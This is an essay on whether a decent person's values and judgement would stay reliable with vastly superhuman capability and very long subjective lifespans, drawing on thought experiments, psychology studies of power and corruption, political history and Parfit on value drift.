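# Whether human values and judgement stay reliable under vastly superhuman capability and very long times

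## The question, and what reliability would mean

Whether human values and judgement would stay reliable under great capability is a question for moral philosophy, psychology and the study of future technology. It concerns a decent, fallible person who gains far more capability than anyone has had so far and keeps it for a very long time. Capability means how much a person can understand, plan and bring about, through their own mind or through tools that obey them. Would such a person still care about the rest of humanity and be wise enough not to ruin things by mistake?

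Take a schoolteacher, kind and sensible, who wakes one morning as an emulation (or upload): a computer simulation of her particular brain that thinks and acts as she would. The computer runs 1,000 times faster than a brain. In one calendar year she therefore lives through 1,000 years of subjective time, which is time as she experiences it. If she puts a question to a friend outside and the friend takes ten seconds to answer, she waits almost three hours. A lawsuit that takes the outside world six months takes five centuries of her life. At a million times brain speed, a subjective year goes by in about 32 seconds. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in a passage that *On the potential of superfast minds* (2024) reproduces, reckoned that an emulation at that speed could do a millennium of intellectual work in one working day. At a mere ten thousand times, it would watch a friend's dropped teacup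 sink towards the carpet for several hours. (For a fall of one metre the figure is nearer 75 minutes, but the point stands.)

### Five things the case runs together

Most people who hear this story picture the teacher as brilliant, fast, nearly immortal, in charge of everyone else and answerable to nobody. Only the speed is in the description. The other traits are separate, and an argument that holds for one often fails for another.

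The easiest distinction to draw is between speed and intelligence. In *The Singularity*, the philosopher Chalmers (2010) treats them as independent, so a mind that only runs faster has not become more intelligent. The teacher can read every book on a subject and check each argument forty times, but she may still fail at a proof that is beyond her ability. The distinction is less clear over time, because a fast thinker has centuries to work out how to become more intelligent. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to Bostrom's book on superintelligence, distinguishes what a kind of mind can do directly from what it can do indirectly, by first turning itself into, or building, another kind of mind.

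Long life is also separate from speed. An emulation that ran at 1,000 times brain speed for one calendar month and then stopped would have experienced about 83 years, an ordinary human lifespan.

Power is the ability to get one's way over others, including when they object. Many hereditary kings had it without unusual capability, and a chess champion's unusual capability brings almost no power. Freedom from correction goes further, because it means that nobody can overrule the person, remove them, or make them listen. A prime minister has a great deal of power, but voters, courts and colleagues can take it away. *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration* draws the same distinction by requiring both that a small group can disempower most people and that the arrangement has become "structurally entrenched".

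### Three routes

A person could gain some of these five gifts in at least three ways, though none of the three provides them all. The person could become an emulation, have their living brain enhanced, or command obedient AI, meaning AI that carries out its user's instructions, accepts correction and does not act on values of its own.

| | Emulation | Enhanced living brain | Command of obedient AI |
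|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | Not by itself | Yes, up to some biological limit | In the AI, not in the person |
| Speed | Yes | Little | In the AI, not in the person |
| Long life | Yes, while the computer runs | Not without separate medicine | Not unless the AI finds a way |
| Power over others | Not by itself | Not by itself | Yes, if others lack AI as strong |
| Freedom from correction | Only from critics too slow to keep up | No | Yes, once AI replaces soldiers and officials |

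Emulation is the purest version of the thought experiment and the furthest from practice. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) uses the word only for a model that produces a brain's outputs by running the same internal causes, at some chosen level of detail. The report contrasts this with a language model trained on someone's diary, which may imitate the diarist's style and opinions very well but will probably invent an answer if asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out. A diary model of the teacher would agree with her on subjects her diary covers well, but might do anything in situations it doesn't cover. A thousand subjective years would take her into such situations, so the model's failures there would tell us little about hers.

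Nobody is close to uploading a human brain. In March 2026 the start-up Eon Systems announced that it had uploaded a fruit fly, and showed a virtual fly walking, grooming and feeding. *Можно ли запустить мозг по карте его связей?* (2026), an article in the Russian science newspaper Троицкий вариант — Наука, explains that researchers have a wiring map of an adult fly's brain, with 139,255 neurons and about 50 million synapses. The map leaves out how strong each connection is and how it changes with learning. A 2024 computer model based on the map gives every neuron the same firing threshold, because nobody can measure the thresholds cell by cell. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation. Even Asimov Press' fairly hopeful *Building Brains on a Computer* expects the first human brain on a computer in the next few decades rather than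 years.

An emulation would also start from a weak position. Whoever owns the hardware can pause the teacher, slow her down or edit her, so she may well have less power after being emulated than she had before. Chalmers argues that, past a certain point, emulating a brain more accurately does not make it more intelligent, and any gain has to come from modifying the emulation afterwards.

Enhancement works on the brain a person already has, through drugs, surgery, genetic changes, implants, or just better education and tools. Chalmers suspects that it can only be a first stage, since living tissue limits how fast a mind can run and the brain's architecture may limit how clever it can get. The blog essay *HIA and X-risk part 1* (HIA is human intelligence amplification) argues for enhancement but warns that if only a few people have access, a minority with bad aims might capture the technology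 and escape society's control, or the minority that has it might begin to deviate morally. On this route, power comes from being cleverer than other people, and it fades if they catch up.

A person who commands obedient AI still thinks at ordinary speed, gets tired and enjoys flattery, but her orders have much larger effects. *Machines of Faithful Obedience* (2025) argues for building AI that follows instructions accurately even in work too complex for people to supervise. The worry is who gives the instructions. Dean, in *These Parchment Barriers*, the launch post of a blog by OpenAI's Strategic Futures team, points out that rulers have always needed soldiers, police, clerks and taxpayers, all of whom could refuse. Machines that fight, administer and earn the state's revenue would remove that need, and with it people's ability to restrain rulers by refusing. Chalmers had noticed years earlier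 that the safety of obedient AI depends on the person controlling it. An AI with no goals of its own looks safer than an autonomous one, he wrote, "at least if it is in the hands of a responsible controller".

Commanding AI is the route people now discuss in practice, because it needs no brain scanning and could put a very small group in charge this century. *Paths to extreme power concentration* (nonplus, 2026) gives about a 23% chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling the future, assuming superintelligence arrives this century and reliably does what its controllers intend. That figure comes from one pseudonymous writer's gut estimates and a simple model built on them, so it is better evidence of people's worries than of the actual odds.

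### Two conditions, four failures

A person with this much capability is reliable only if their values still favour humanity and their judgement serves those values well enough. Judgement here means skill at working out what one's values require and what one's actions will cause.

A system's values would have to favour humans, because indifference would not be enough. Chalmers argues that if a vastly superhuman system valued scientific progress but was neutral about human existence, we could not expect humans to survive in the long run. If it valued humans only as one kind of conscious life among others, their chances would be unclear. He is more hopeful about minds that started out human, because they would probably keep the basic values of their sources, including faults that we at least understand. But he also thinks circumstances could shift those values. For example, emulations with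 an ordinary wish to survive might value emulations more than biological humans do.

The condition on judgement is needed because good intentions don't guarantee good results. *HIA and X-risk part 1* uses the example of surgery. Anyone with a knife can harm a patient, but helping one takes detailed knowledge of where to cut and what to do next. How good a person's judgement must be depends on how many grave decisions they make and whether they can reverse them. Suppose the teacher makes one irreversible decision each subjective year, each with a one-in-a-thousand chance of catastrophe, which would be superb judgement by human standards. If the risks are independent and she never improves, her chance of getting through 1,000 such decisions without a catastrophe is 0.999 to the power of 1,000, or about 37%. At her speed, she would make those 1,000 decisions in one calendar year.

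Chalmers doubts that higher intelligence would necessarily repair this, since intelligence may go closely with the ability to calculate and less closely with wisdom. *HIA and X-risk part 1* replies, in effect, that wisdom and judgement are themselves hard cognitive tasks, and that even values rest on understanding that somebody had to work out. The reply seems strongest for the half of judgement that predicts consequences. It is much less obvious that intelligence is the limiting factor in the other half, knowing what one's own values require in a strange case.

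The two conditions can fail in four ways. Corruption is a change for the worse in values or conduct caused by holding power. The teacher begins by reading every complaint against her and ends by punishing those who complain. (Psychologists dispute how much power changes people and how much it reveals what they were already like.) Value drift is a change in what a person cares about that their earlier self would not endorse, and it can happen without power. After six hundred years, mostly alone, the teacher cares more about number theory than about the people outside, for whom only seven months have passed. Values can also fail without changing, because they were never tested in the situation at hand. She has always believed in one person, one vote, but has never had to apply it to a man who can make ten thousand copies of himself before polling day. Lastly, she may have good values but make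 mistakes in acting on them. She wipes out a mosquito species to end malaria, and a harvest fails because she missed what else depended on the insect.

From outside, the damage might look much the same in each case, but different changes would have prevented it. If she had lived as long without her power, she would not have punished her critics, though she might still have drifted off into number theory. With an ordinary lifespan, she would not have had the six centuries in which she drifted. Neither change would have saved her voting rule, which fails as soon as people can copy themselves. A better understanding of ecology would have saved only the harvest. The failures also make each other worse, since a ruler who punishes complaints soon stops hearing about failed harvests.

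### Reliable by whose standard?

All this assumes that somebody can say when values have got worse, and there are at least three candidates for the job.

One standard for judging reliability is the person's earlier self. This is practical because the earlier self exists before the experiment begins and can write down what she would and would not accept, but it also preserves her mistakes. Another standard is the judgement of other people, who have to live with the results. However, they disagree among themselves, and a sufficiently capable person could win their approval by altering what they want. Chalmers raises this danger for AI, which might fulfil our values by changing them, but it also applies to powerful humans. The remaining standard is moral truth, if there is any.

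The three can conflict over the same change. A Virginia planter of 1750 might be gentle with his family, honest in business and sure that slavery is part of the natural order. Suppose he becomes an emulation, thinks for two hundred subjective years, and comes out determined to free every slave in the colony. His earlier self and his neighbours would call this derangement, though the people they enslaved would not. By the definition above it is value drift, but if there are moral truths, he has moved towards one. A rule that protected his original values from change would have counted as a safety measure, yet it would have preserved his belief in slavery. Decent people today presumably hold some convictions of the same sort, and they cannot tell by introspection which ones they are.

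Appealing to moral truth helps only if a mind that improves in other ways would tend to find it. Chalmers describes the old disagreement between David Hume and Immanuel Kant over whether rationality leads to morality. Hume held that a being could value anything, however intelligent and rational it was. Kant held that full rationality brings morality with it, in which case an explosion of intelligence might bring an explosion of goodness. Chalmers leans towards Hume without being certain, and adds that even if intelligence does constrain values, it need not push them towards morality.

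What is morally right might also be bad for humans. Chalmers notes that replacing all humans with other systems would plausibly be bad from our point of view, but that there is a case for calling it objectively good if the worth of a life depends on its intelligence and complexity. A person who reasoned her way to that conclusion, and was right, would meet the standard of moral truth, but her values would no longer favour humanity.

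## Whether power corrupts people or reveals them

The most common reason for distrusting the schoolteacher is that people expect power to corrupt her, a worry that doesn't depend on emulation. Plato gave it its best-known form in book II of the *Republic*, where Glaucon, one of the speakers, tells the story of Gyges, a shepherd in the service of the king of Lydia. In the translation that Introduction to Ethics' *Why Be Moral?* reprints, a storm and an earthquake open the ground, and Gyges climbs down and takes a gold ring from a corpse. He discovers that turning the ring makes him invisible, then seduces the queen, kills the king and takes the throne.

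Glaucon asks his listeners to imagine two such rings, one for a just man and one for an unjust man, and predicts that the two would soon behave alike. On this view, people act justly because they would be caught if they didn't. Glaucon is playing devil's advocate, and Socrates spends most of the book replying that injustice ruins the soul of whoever gets away with it. His reply may show that Gyges acted foolishly, but it doesn't settle how many people would do the same.

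In 1887 the historian Lord Acton wrote, "Power tends to corrupt, and absolute power corrupts absolutely," in a letter to Mandell Creighton, a clergyman whose history of the popes Acton thought too forgiving. Acton was arguing about how harshly historians should judge powerful people, and he did not explain how power corrupts. His next remark, that great men are almost always bad men, would be just as true if power had not changed them and bad men were better at gaining it.

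### Three explanations of one crooked mayor

Suppose a mayor enters office with a clean record and, ten years later, is taking a cut of every building contract. Power may have changed his character, and he now feels entitled to money he would once have been ashamed to take. Or he may always have been willing to take it, but previously worked at a bank where auditors would have caught him. Or perhaps the town's honest people never wanted to be mayor, so voters had only dishonest candidates to choose from.

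If power changes character, the teacher's forty years of decency tell us little about how she would behave with it. If power only removes restraints, her future depends on what she is already like when nobody can stop her. Ordinary life rarely shows that, but a clever enough test might. And if the trouble is that bad people seek power, history's tyrants are a biased sample, and somebody who woke up one morning with power she never asked for has much less to fear from their example. (How far those who seize power differ from everyone else matters most for the comparison between one trusted person and the alternatives, which comes later.)

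The explanations can all be true of the same man. It matters little to his victims whether power changed his values or let him act on the ones he already had. A change in conduct is enough for corruption, so a mayor who always wanted the money still counts as corrupted once he starts taking it.

Power can also make a person more harmful without changing her character. A headteacher who finds her cousins a few hours' work each summer is being a good relative, and most people would forgive her. If she still finds work for them when she runs a national economy, the same small fault does enormous damage. A study that measured only the harm powerful people do would wrongly classify her as corrupted.

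### An evolutionary argument, and where it is weak

The most developed argument that power would change even a sincere person comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of AI. Its premises are these:

1. Among our ancestors, people who gained power over their band and used it selfishly, for mates and for food for their children, left more descendants.
2. Nobody gains power by announcing such aims, and people are imperfect liars, so an ambitious hypocrite risks exposure.
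3. Natural selection therefore favoured people who honestly believed that the present leaders were corrupt and that they themselves would rule for everyone's good, but who found power sweet once they had it and found reasons to use it for themselves.
4. People alive today have inherited that disposition, and they cannot detect it by examining their own motives beforehand.

On this account the young revolutionary is sincere. He no more plans to exploit his followers than a hungry person plans to store energy for the winter, but gaining power switches on certain pleasures and justifications in his mind. In *Ends Don’t Justify Means (Among Humans)*, Yudkowsky calls this running on "corrupted hardware". He concludes that if seizing power seems to you best for everybody, that is poor evidence that it would be, because it would seem the same to people about to become tyrants.

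Suppose, to use invented numbers, that nine in ten people who would rule well feel sure they would, and that eight in ten people who would become tyrants feel just as sure that they would rule well. Learning that the teacher feels sure then multiplies the odds that she would rule well by 9/8. If the odds were even before, her chance of ruling well rises only from 50% to about 53%. Yudkowsky therefore recommends a flat rule against cheating to seize power for the good of the tribe, even when doing so would in fact be good for the tribe. He points out that if the rule leaves out that last clause, people reply that in their own case the benefit is real.

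The premise about ancestral chiefs is open to doubt, because many hunter-gatherer bands seem to have had no chief with real power. Anthropologists such as Christopher Boehm describe bands whose members mock, desert or even kill a man who tries to dominate them. If our ancestors mostly lived like that, too few of them held great power for selection to shape how people use it. Yudkowsky acknowledges this difficulty. But it may not help the teacher's case. A long history of bands punishing bullies would favour people who restrain themselves while the band can punish them, which is roughly how Glaucon described people.

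Evolution could also have solved the same problem by making people better liars, rather than through honest self-deception. Presumably listeners would have become better at catching lies too, and a person who believes his own story gives them less to catch. That explanation is plausible, but it only describes what could have happened. The fact that reformers often disappoint does not confirm it, since they would also disappoint if the most ruthless members of a movement tended to end up running it.

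Power may also corrupt people without any evolved disposition to be corrupted. People learn to enjoy whatever works, so a person whose orders are obeyed, whose jokes always get a laugh and who faces no consequences for her mistakes will pick up some bad habits through ordinary learning. For most purposes this explanation supports the same warning about power, but it has different implications for a cure. An inherited mental circuit with only one function might be removable, whereas bad habits that come from a general ability to learn could only be removed along with that ability.

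Even if the disposition exists, it might not respond to the teacher's situation. Selection would have tied it to faces, deference, food and sex among a few dozen people. As an emulation, she has no body to feed and no prospect of children in the usual way, and if she governs a billion people, she would know most of them only as numbers in a report. But people respond to plenty of things their ancestors never met, sometimes more strongly than to the originals. Sweets, for example, can appeal more than fruit. Billions of obedient subjects might likewise trigger the disposition more strongly than a few dozen would.

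An emulation could in principle edit out the disposition to be corrupted by power, and a mind very unlike a human one might never have had it. Yudkowsky argues that a well-designed AI would not be corrupted by power, since the tendency is "a specific biological adaptation" that won't appear in code by itself. But an accurate copy of the teacher's brain would copy whatever is wrong with it, including any such adaptation. Nobody today could identify the part to delete, and researchers still can't measure the firing thresholds of a fly's neurons.

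Yudkowsky does think people can resist the temptation, and cites George Washington's refusal of a crown. But he praises Washington for refusing power, not for ruling well with it. The rule against seizing power is good advice whichever of the three explanations of the crooked mayor is right, but it doesn't help someone who already has power decide how to use it.

### Kindness between equals

A related argument starts from kindness instead of ambition. Issawiki's *Human safety problem* quotes a comment that offers the pessimistic thought that human friendliness is largely a means of cooperating with people of similar power, and "often breaks down when the human acquires a lot of power". A villager who shares her harvest in a good year gets help in a bad one, and if she doesn't share, her neighbours shun her. If she had a private army and a granary that never emptied, she would no longer have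 these reasons to share.

The benefits a person gets from sharing may be her own reason to share, or only the reason sharing evolved. If she shares because she has calculated that it benefits her, she will stop soon after it no longer does. But evolution may have made people cooperate by making them fond of each other. Sex evolved because it leads to children, yet people who use contraception still want it. Affection that evolved because it was useful could likewise persist after it stops being useful, unless it also evolved to weaken whenever the other person has nothing to offer.

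People are sometimes kind when they can gain nothing from it. In the dictator game, a standard experiment, one person divides a sum of money and a stranger has to accept whatever is left. In a 2011 review of well over a hundred papers on the game, Christoph Engel found that the average divider gave away about 28%. People also nurse the dying and leave money to charities in their wills. But most people who would never hurt a dog pay for pigs to be slaughtered, and conquerors who loved their own children have enslaved other people's. Kindness towards the powerless is uneven, and the powerful usually decide who receives it.

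*Human Values Are Contingent*, a companion text to the AI risk book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, suggests another origin for sympathy. Brains took a shortcut in predicting other people by running part of their own machinery as if they were the other person, which is why we wince at someone else's pain. Sympathy of this kind doesn't require equal power, but it does require the same kind of brain. An emulation of the teacher would start with that likeness, so her sympathy would be at more risk from changes she made to herself than from her power. Perhaps speed would also threaten it, since it is hard to imagine being a friend who takes three hours to finish a sentence.

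### What people do when an experimenter gives them power

Experiments can settle at least one part of the dispute, because choosing at random who gets power prevents ambitious or greedy people from selecting themselves into it.

Bendahan, Zehnder and colleagues (2015), in *Leader corruption depends on power and testosterone*, did this with real money. They drew 162 leaders at random from 478 students at a Swiss business school. Each leader divided points, later exchanged for cash, with followers who sat in the same room but had no say and never learned who their leader was. A leader with one follower started with 220 points to the follower's 190. The leader could leave things alone, or give up 10 points so that the follower gained 20, or gain 50 points at a cost of 60 to the follower. Some leaders had a fourth option that brought them 150 points at a cost of 180. Every greedy choice therefore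 took more from followers than it gave the leader. The researchers varied power in two ways, through the number of followers and the number of options. These are the estimated chances that a leader chose one of the greedy options:

| | Three options | Four options |
|---|---|---|
| One follower | 39% | 59% |
| Three followers | 61% | 78% |

The chance doubled from the weakest leaders to the strongest, but it was already 39% for someone with one follower and a single modest opportunity to exploit them.

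A second experiment set a moral standard and then followed leaders over time. Before anyone knew who would lead, the researchers asked all the students what a responsible leader should do. Only about 3% chose the greedy option, and the researchers announced this result to everyone. Then 168 leaders played three stages of five rounds, all starting with one follower and three options. Of these leaders, 72 were picked at random to gain two more followers in the second stage and the very greedy option in the third.

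Of the leaders who had rejected the greedy option beforehand, 47% of those whose power stayed low kept to their own standard throughout the last two stages. Among those who gained power, 19% did. The estimated chance that an empowered leader would be greedy in all five rounds of a stage went from 20% to 25% and then to 39%, while for the others it stayed near 14%. (The winnings were worth having, too. Leaders took home $59 on average and up to $98.)

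Bendahan and colleagues conclude that power corrupts. The random draw rules out the possibility that greedy people sought out the stronger positions, but it does not show that anybody's character changed. The researchers held the total loss to followers constant when they added followers, so each follower lost less. In the second experiment, a leader with one follower could gain 50 points by making that follower lose 60, which left the follower with 10. With three followers, each was left with 50. Somebody who is happy to profit unless it leaves another person with almost nothing would refuse with one follower and accept with three, without any change in character.

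The timing suggests something similar. Gaining followers produced only a small rise in greed, just short of statistical significance. Most of the increase came in the third stage, when the leaders were offered three times as much for being greedy. Temptation grew along with power, as it generally does in life, so it is hard to tell whether the leaders' characters changed or they were responding to the larger reward. The experiment never reduced a leader's power, which would have helped separate the two explanations. If a leader who had been greedy with three followers became fair again with one, power had only given him the opportunity to be greedy, but if he stayed greedy, something in him had changed.

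Mead and co-workers (2018) came closer to measuring a change in the person. According to the University of Melbourne's *Power corrupts because it inflates narcissism*, they took saliva samples from 206 people, gave them tasks, and told them all that they had achieved the best leadership score. They then told half that they would be the boss of a group, with control over subordinates and rewards, and the other half that they would share control. Afterwards, everyone completed the most widely used narcissism questionnaire. The researchers focused on the part that covers entitlement and willingness to exploit others, and reported that power raised scores on it among people with high testosterone. This is evidence that power changes how people see themselves. But the bosses answered the questionnaire minutes after hearing of their promotion, so their scores may reflect a good mood, and nobody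 followed them for a year to see whether the feeling lasted.

In the Swiss study, power made leaders greedier whatever their testosterone level, but the effect was more than twice as strong in those with high levels as in those with low ones. This complicates planning an emulation, because somebody would have to decide how much of the hormone's effect on the brain to simulate.

### Does decency protect anyone?

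The teacher in this case is assumed to be decent, so it matters a good deal whether decent people handle power better. Experiments on this question have produced conflicting results.

*Does power corrupt or enable?* (DeCelles and colleagues, 2012) found that the effect of power depends on a person's moral identity, which is how central being fair, caring and honest is to their idea of who they are. In a survey of 173 working adults, those with a weak moral identity acted more selfishly when they felt powerful, while those with a strong one acted less selfishly. An experiment with about a hundred students found the same pattern. The researchers had some of the students write about a time when they had power, then let everyone draw points from a shared pool that would run out if people took too much. Among those who had written about power, students with a weak moral identity took about 7.5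 points out of a possible 10, and students with a strong one took about 5.5. Feeling powerful made students with a strong moral identity more aware of the moral side of the situation and made those with a weak one less aware of it.

That would be very good news for the teacher. But Bendahan and colleagues had also expected honesty to protect leaders, and their results did not support this. Leaders who scored high on a personality test of honesty made fewer greedy choices at the start, but the researchers found no sign that they resisted growing power better than anyone else. With only 72 empowered leaders, the study could easily have missed a modest protective effect. The two studies also measured different traits, and writing an essay about power is milder than controlling somebody's wages. If the Swiss result is right, decent people behave better at first, but their decency does little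 to stop them getting worse as they gain power.

Several other researchers agree with DeCelles and describe power as an amplifier. A study by Van Dijke and three colleagues, summarised by Rotterdam School of Management, found that power at work made less selfish people more helpful and selfish people less helpful. According to *Interpersonal Power* (2013), a review of the field, power can profoundly change people and also frees them to express what they already are, so individual differences may decide whether the outcome is good or bad.

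However, power might amplify something less stable than character. Lamprinakos and colleagues reported in 2024 that power can increase or reduce cheating, depending on what people are thinking when feeling powerful makes them more confident in their thoughts. If that is how it works, good character helps by making good thoughts more frequent, while a very long life gives bad ones more chances to occur. Someone who has one vindictive idea a year is mild by human standards, but over the teacher's 1,000 subjective years, she would have a thousand such ideas and the means to carry out each one.

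### A famous experiment that did not hold up

Psychologists have also proposed that power makes people stop considering how things look to others. The best-known evidence is a 2006 experiment by Adam Galinsky and colleagues. They asked 57 students to recall either a time when they had power over somebody or a time when somebody had power over them, and then to draw a capital E on their own foreheads. An E drawn to read correctly from the student's own point of view looks backwards to anyone facing them. A third of the students who had recalled having power drew it that way, against 12% of the others.

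The demonstration's sample was small enough that the difference comes down to a handful of people. Ebersole, Atherton and colleagues (2016), in *Many Labs 3*, repeated it as part of a project with some 3,400 participants from 20 university pools and an online sample, and found no evidence of an effect. FORRT's *Power and Perspectives Not Taken*, an entry in a public record of repeated experiments, lists the result as a failed replication. Calin-Jageman and Kasprzyk (2017), in *Direct and Conceptual Replications of Galinsky Et Al. (2006) Experiment 1*, repeated the experiment in person and with online groups in the United States and Britain, and only the American online group leaned the way the theory predicts.

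The new results gave an overall odds ratio of 0.85 (95% interval 0.55 to 1.33), where 1 would mean that power made no difference. The original percentages imply a ratio of about 3.6, or about 0.28 with the groups reversed. Both lie well outside the interval, so the new results are hard to reconcile with an effect close to the size of the original.

Lammers and colleagues defend the method by arguing that recalling power affects people only when the memory comes to them easily, which might explain why some repeats fail. They may be right, but they offered this explanation after the failures. The failures also cast doubt on other research, because many studies of power, including DeCelles' experiment, only asked people to remember having power. Powerful people may well be bad at seeing other points of view, but the forehead experiment is no longer much evidence for that.

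### What several hundred studies add up to

Pooling experiments helps when single ones are this fragile. The largest meta-analysis, *The approach-inhibition theory of power* (2025) by Tyler Sabey and colleagues, combines 1,712 results from 813 samples with 269,534 people. It tests a 2003 theory that power turns people towards rewards and makes them act freely, while lack of power makes them watch for threats and hold back. The results supported the theory. Power increased the pull towards rewards more than it reduced fear, and it affected behaviour more through feelings than through thoughts.

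The freedom to act that comes with power can lead someone to speak up against a bad decision or to grope a secretary. W. P. Carey School of Business' *Why power makes people bolder* (2026) reports that research links power both to helping and to aggression, risky decisions and sexual harassment, and quotes Sabey's comparison, "Power is like caffeine." The finding about risk may be as serious as anything about greed, because a bold, cheerful ruler with good values can still do a great deal of harm if she pays more attention to rewards than to dangers.

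Zhu, He and Sun (2024), in *The effects of state power on prosocial behavior*, tested the moral question more directly by pooling 106 results, from 48 papers and 14,871 people, on whether a temporary feeling of power makes people more or less likely to help, give or cooperate. On average it did neither, but the effect depended on whether other people could see what they did, as Glaucon would have expected. When others could see, people who felt powerful were more generous than those who felt powerless, by a large 0.75 of a standard deviation. When nobody could see, they were less generous by 0.37, though the interval for that figure just includes zero.

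The finding that powerful people are generous when observed and turn mean when unobserved resembles the story of the ring of Gyges, but it deserves some suspicion. It rests on ten results for visible behaviour and thirteen for unseen behaviour. In the published list of studies, five of those thirteen have a minus sign, but their intervals lie mostly or wholly above zero and do not contain the listed figure, so either the signs or the intervals are wrong. The results for visible behaviour have no such problem. The evidence for generosity in front of an audience is therefore fairly good, but the evidence for meanness without one is weak until somebody checks the table.

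Having power is also different from feeling powerful. Wei and Jiao (2025), in *The behavioral theory of approach-inhibition of power*, combined 261 results from 154 studies and found that feeling powerful predicts behaviour better than holding a position of power does. Holding such a position makes people feel powerful, which makes them less inhibited, but it also directly makes them more restrained. A natural explanation is that real positions come with duties and with people who are watching. If so, someone who gained the same power without any office would become less inhibited, with nothing to offset it.

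### Rulers and their years in office

Experiments on power last an afternoon, while the teacher's case concerns centuries. Politicians hold power for years or decades, but they are not a random sample, and those who stay in office differ from those who leave.

Decio Coviello and Stefano Gagliarducci avoided this problem in a 2017 study of Italian mayors. They compared towns where the sitting mayor had barely won another term with towns where the mayor had barely lost. When a few dozen votes decide an election, the result is largely luck, so the two groups of towns should otherwise be alike. They also used a reform that limited mayors to two terms but allowed those already in office one more, which gave some mayors extra time for reasons unrelated to their characters. With both methods, they found that longer tenure reduced the number of firms bidding for public contracts, raised the price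 the town paid, and made the winner more likely to be a local firm or one that had won before.

This is the best evidence that time in power itself does harm, and it concerns ordinary officials whom voters could still remove. It is less clear whether a mayor's values have changed by his third term, though his acquaintances certainly have. Coviello and Gagliarducci suspect that mayors and local firms gradually learn to collude. A mayor might come to feel entitled to his friends' gratitude, but he might equally be as honest as ever and have stopped looking for new builders because he knows and likes the old ones.

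The evidence is weaker and the harm greater for rulers whom nobody can vote out. Kostadis Papaioannou and Jan Luiten van Zanden reported in 2015 that the longer dictators stay in office, the more their countries' economies suffer. The rulers may get worse over time, or they may govern as they always did while their cronies take over more and more industries. Weak institutions may also both keep a country poor and make it easy to rule for thirty years. Dictators who last that long are also a selected group, because they have survived plots that removed others, and ruthlessness probably helped them do so.

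David Owen, a doctor who became British foreign secretary, and the psychiatrist Jonathan Davidson made the strongest claim that office changes a person. In 2009 they proposed "hubris syndrome", a disorder people acquire through power. They listed 14 symptoms, including contempt for advice, a messianic manner and a belief that one answers only to history or God, and required at least three for a diagnosis. They reviewed a century of American presidents and British prime ministers and found the full syndrome in David Lloyd George, Neville Chamberlain, Margaret Thatcher, Tony Blair and George W. Bush.

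They had no random assignment and no comparison group, and they diagnosed people whose wars and downfalls they already knew about. Owen had been a political opponent of at least one of them. A reader who disliked a different set of leaders could probably produce a different list. But they also say the syndrome usually fades after the leader loses office, which would be valuable to know if it held up, because it bears on the test that the Swiss experiment left out. If so, power changed these people only while they held it, though that offers little reassurance about someone who holds power for a thousand years.

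### How much of this applies to the teacher

The laboratory findings come from small amounts of power held briefly. In the Swiss study, a 21-year-old student held power over three classmates for ten rounds. Nobody knows how the effect changes with more power or more time. It might level off, since some people in every condition refused to be greedy, and people may get used to power. Or small permissions might build on each other for centuries. Greed rose from stage to stage in the Swiss study because the experimenters kept raising the leaders' power. Leaders whose power stayed constant did not get greedier over time.

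The experiments may also mislead because of what people took in them. A student can use another $40, but a person who commands a planet's economy can have anything money buys and leave 99.9% of the wealth for others, so greed should affect her much less. The remaining desires are those that other people's freedom obstructs, such as wanting to be admired, to win an argument, or to have children brought up in the way she is certain is right. No experiment here tested these desires in people with anything like that much power, and they seem a likelier danger than greed in a schoolteacher who had it.

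Historical rulers held power on a relevant scale, but they lived in fear of being overthrown. A dictator who kills his generals may be cruel, or he may have correctly concluded that they were planning to kill him. Much of what looks like corruption in such rulers could be what they had to do to survive, and a ruler whom nobody could overthrow would not have to do it. Some people infer that secure power would make its holder kinder, an argument that belongs with the case for improvement under long reflection.

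Fear drives rulers to crush their rivals, but it also makes them hesitate before they rob everyone else. The students are a better guide than the dictators to how leaders behave without fear, because no follower could vote them out, punish them or even find out who they were. They had no enemies to use as an excuse, and they had just said in a poll what a responsible leader ought to do. Even among leaders who never had more than one follower, 53% of those who had rejected the greedy option went on to choose it at least once in the last ten rounds.

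## How values change over very long lives

Even if power does not affect the schoolteacher's character, after six centuries she could want things that would have appalled her at the start. This is value drift, a change in what a person cares about that their earlier self would not endorse.

In that definition, what a person cares about means her final aims and how she ranks them, as distinct from her beliefs about how to achieve them. Her earlier self would endorse a change if, told the truth about the new values and how they came about, she would accept the two taken together. Such a change is not drift, however large it is.

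Learning new facts is therefore not drift. If the teacher pays for school uniforms in a poor district, reads that free lunches would keep more children in class, and moves her money to lunches, she still wants the same thing. If she stops giving because she has lost her job, that is not drift either.

Growing up is harder to classify, because most of it passes the test but some of it fails. Most of it passes because children expect to want different things as adults. An eight-year-old boy who finds kissing disgusting would be indignant to hear that he will come to like it, but if someone told him that this happens to nearly everyone and that he won't mind, he would probably shrug. However, a girl who swears never to eat animals, and at thirty eats them without a thought, has drifted, even if her parents think she has matured.

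A change in values is moral progress if the new values are better, even if the earlier self would have rejected them. A change can therefore be both drift and progress, as when the Virginia planter turned against slavery. Drift matters here because other people trusted the teacher based on the values she started with. If she no longer holds those values, they lose their reason for trusting her, whether her new values are better or worse.

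### The nobleman who distrusted his older self

In a passage of *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that *Parfit and the Russians* quotes, the philosopher Derek Parfit imagines a young nineteenth-century Russian who tries to guard against a change in his own values. The man will inherit vast estates in several years. He is a socialist and means to give the land to the peasants, but he knows that his ideals may fade. He therefore signs a document that will give the land away automatically and that he can revoke only with his wife's consent, and he makes her promise to refuse it even if he asks. In the part of the story that Futility Closet's *Persons and Promises* (2016) reprints, he adds that if he loses his ideals, she should think that he has ceased to exist, and regard the man who asks as "his corrupted later self". Years later he inherits the estates and asks her to consent to revoking the document.

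If his ideals faded as he got used to comfort, the case is clear under the definition, because the young man has already said that he rejects both the result and the way it came about. But suppose the older man has watched a neighbour give land away and seen moneylenders take it from the peasants within two years. He still wants the peasants to prosper but no longer believes that this document will help them. He has learned something, and the young man might well have agreed with him if he had known it too. His wife has to work out which has happened, and asking him won't help, because a man who had merely grown fond of his estates would give the same reason.

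The case also shows that identifying drift does not settle whose wishes should win. Parfit argued in *Later selves and moral principles* (1973) that a person's identity over time consists of psychological links that vary in strength, and that past commitments bind less when those links are weak. On that view, the older Russian owes less to his younger self's plan. But his wife made her promise to the young man, and if he has in effect gone, nobody can release her from it. *How should we treat our future selves?* defends the older man's side with what it calls a right to an open present, a later self's claim to live by her own principles. Many readers would change sides if a young reactionary were trying to bind his future socialist self.

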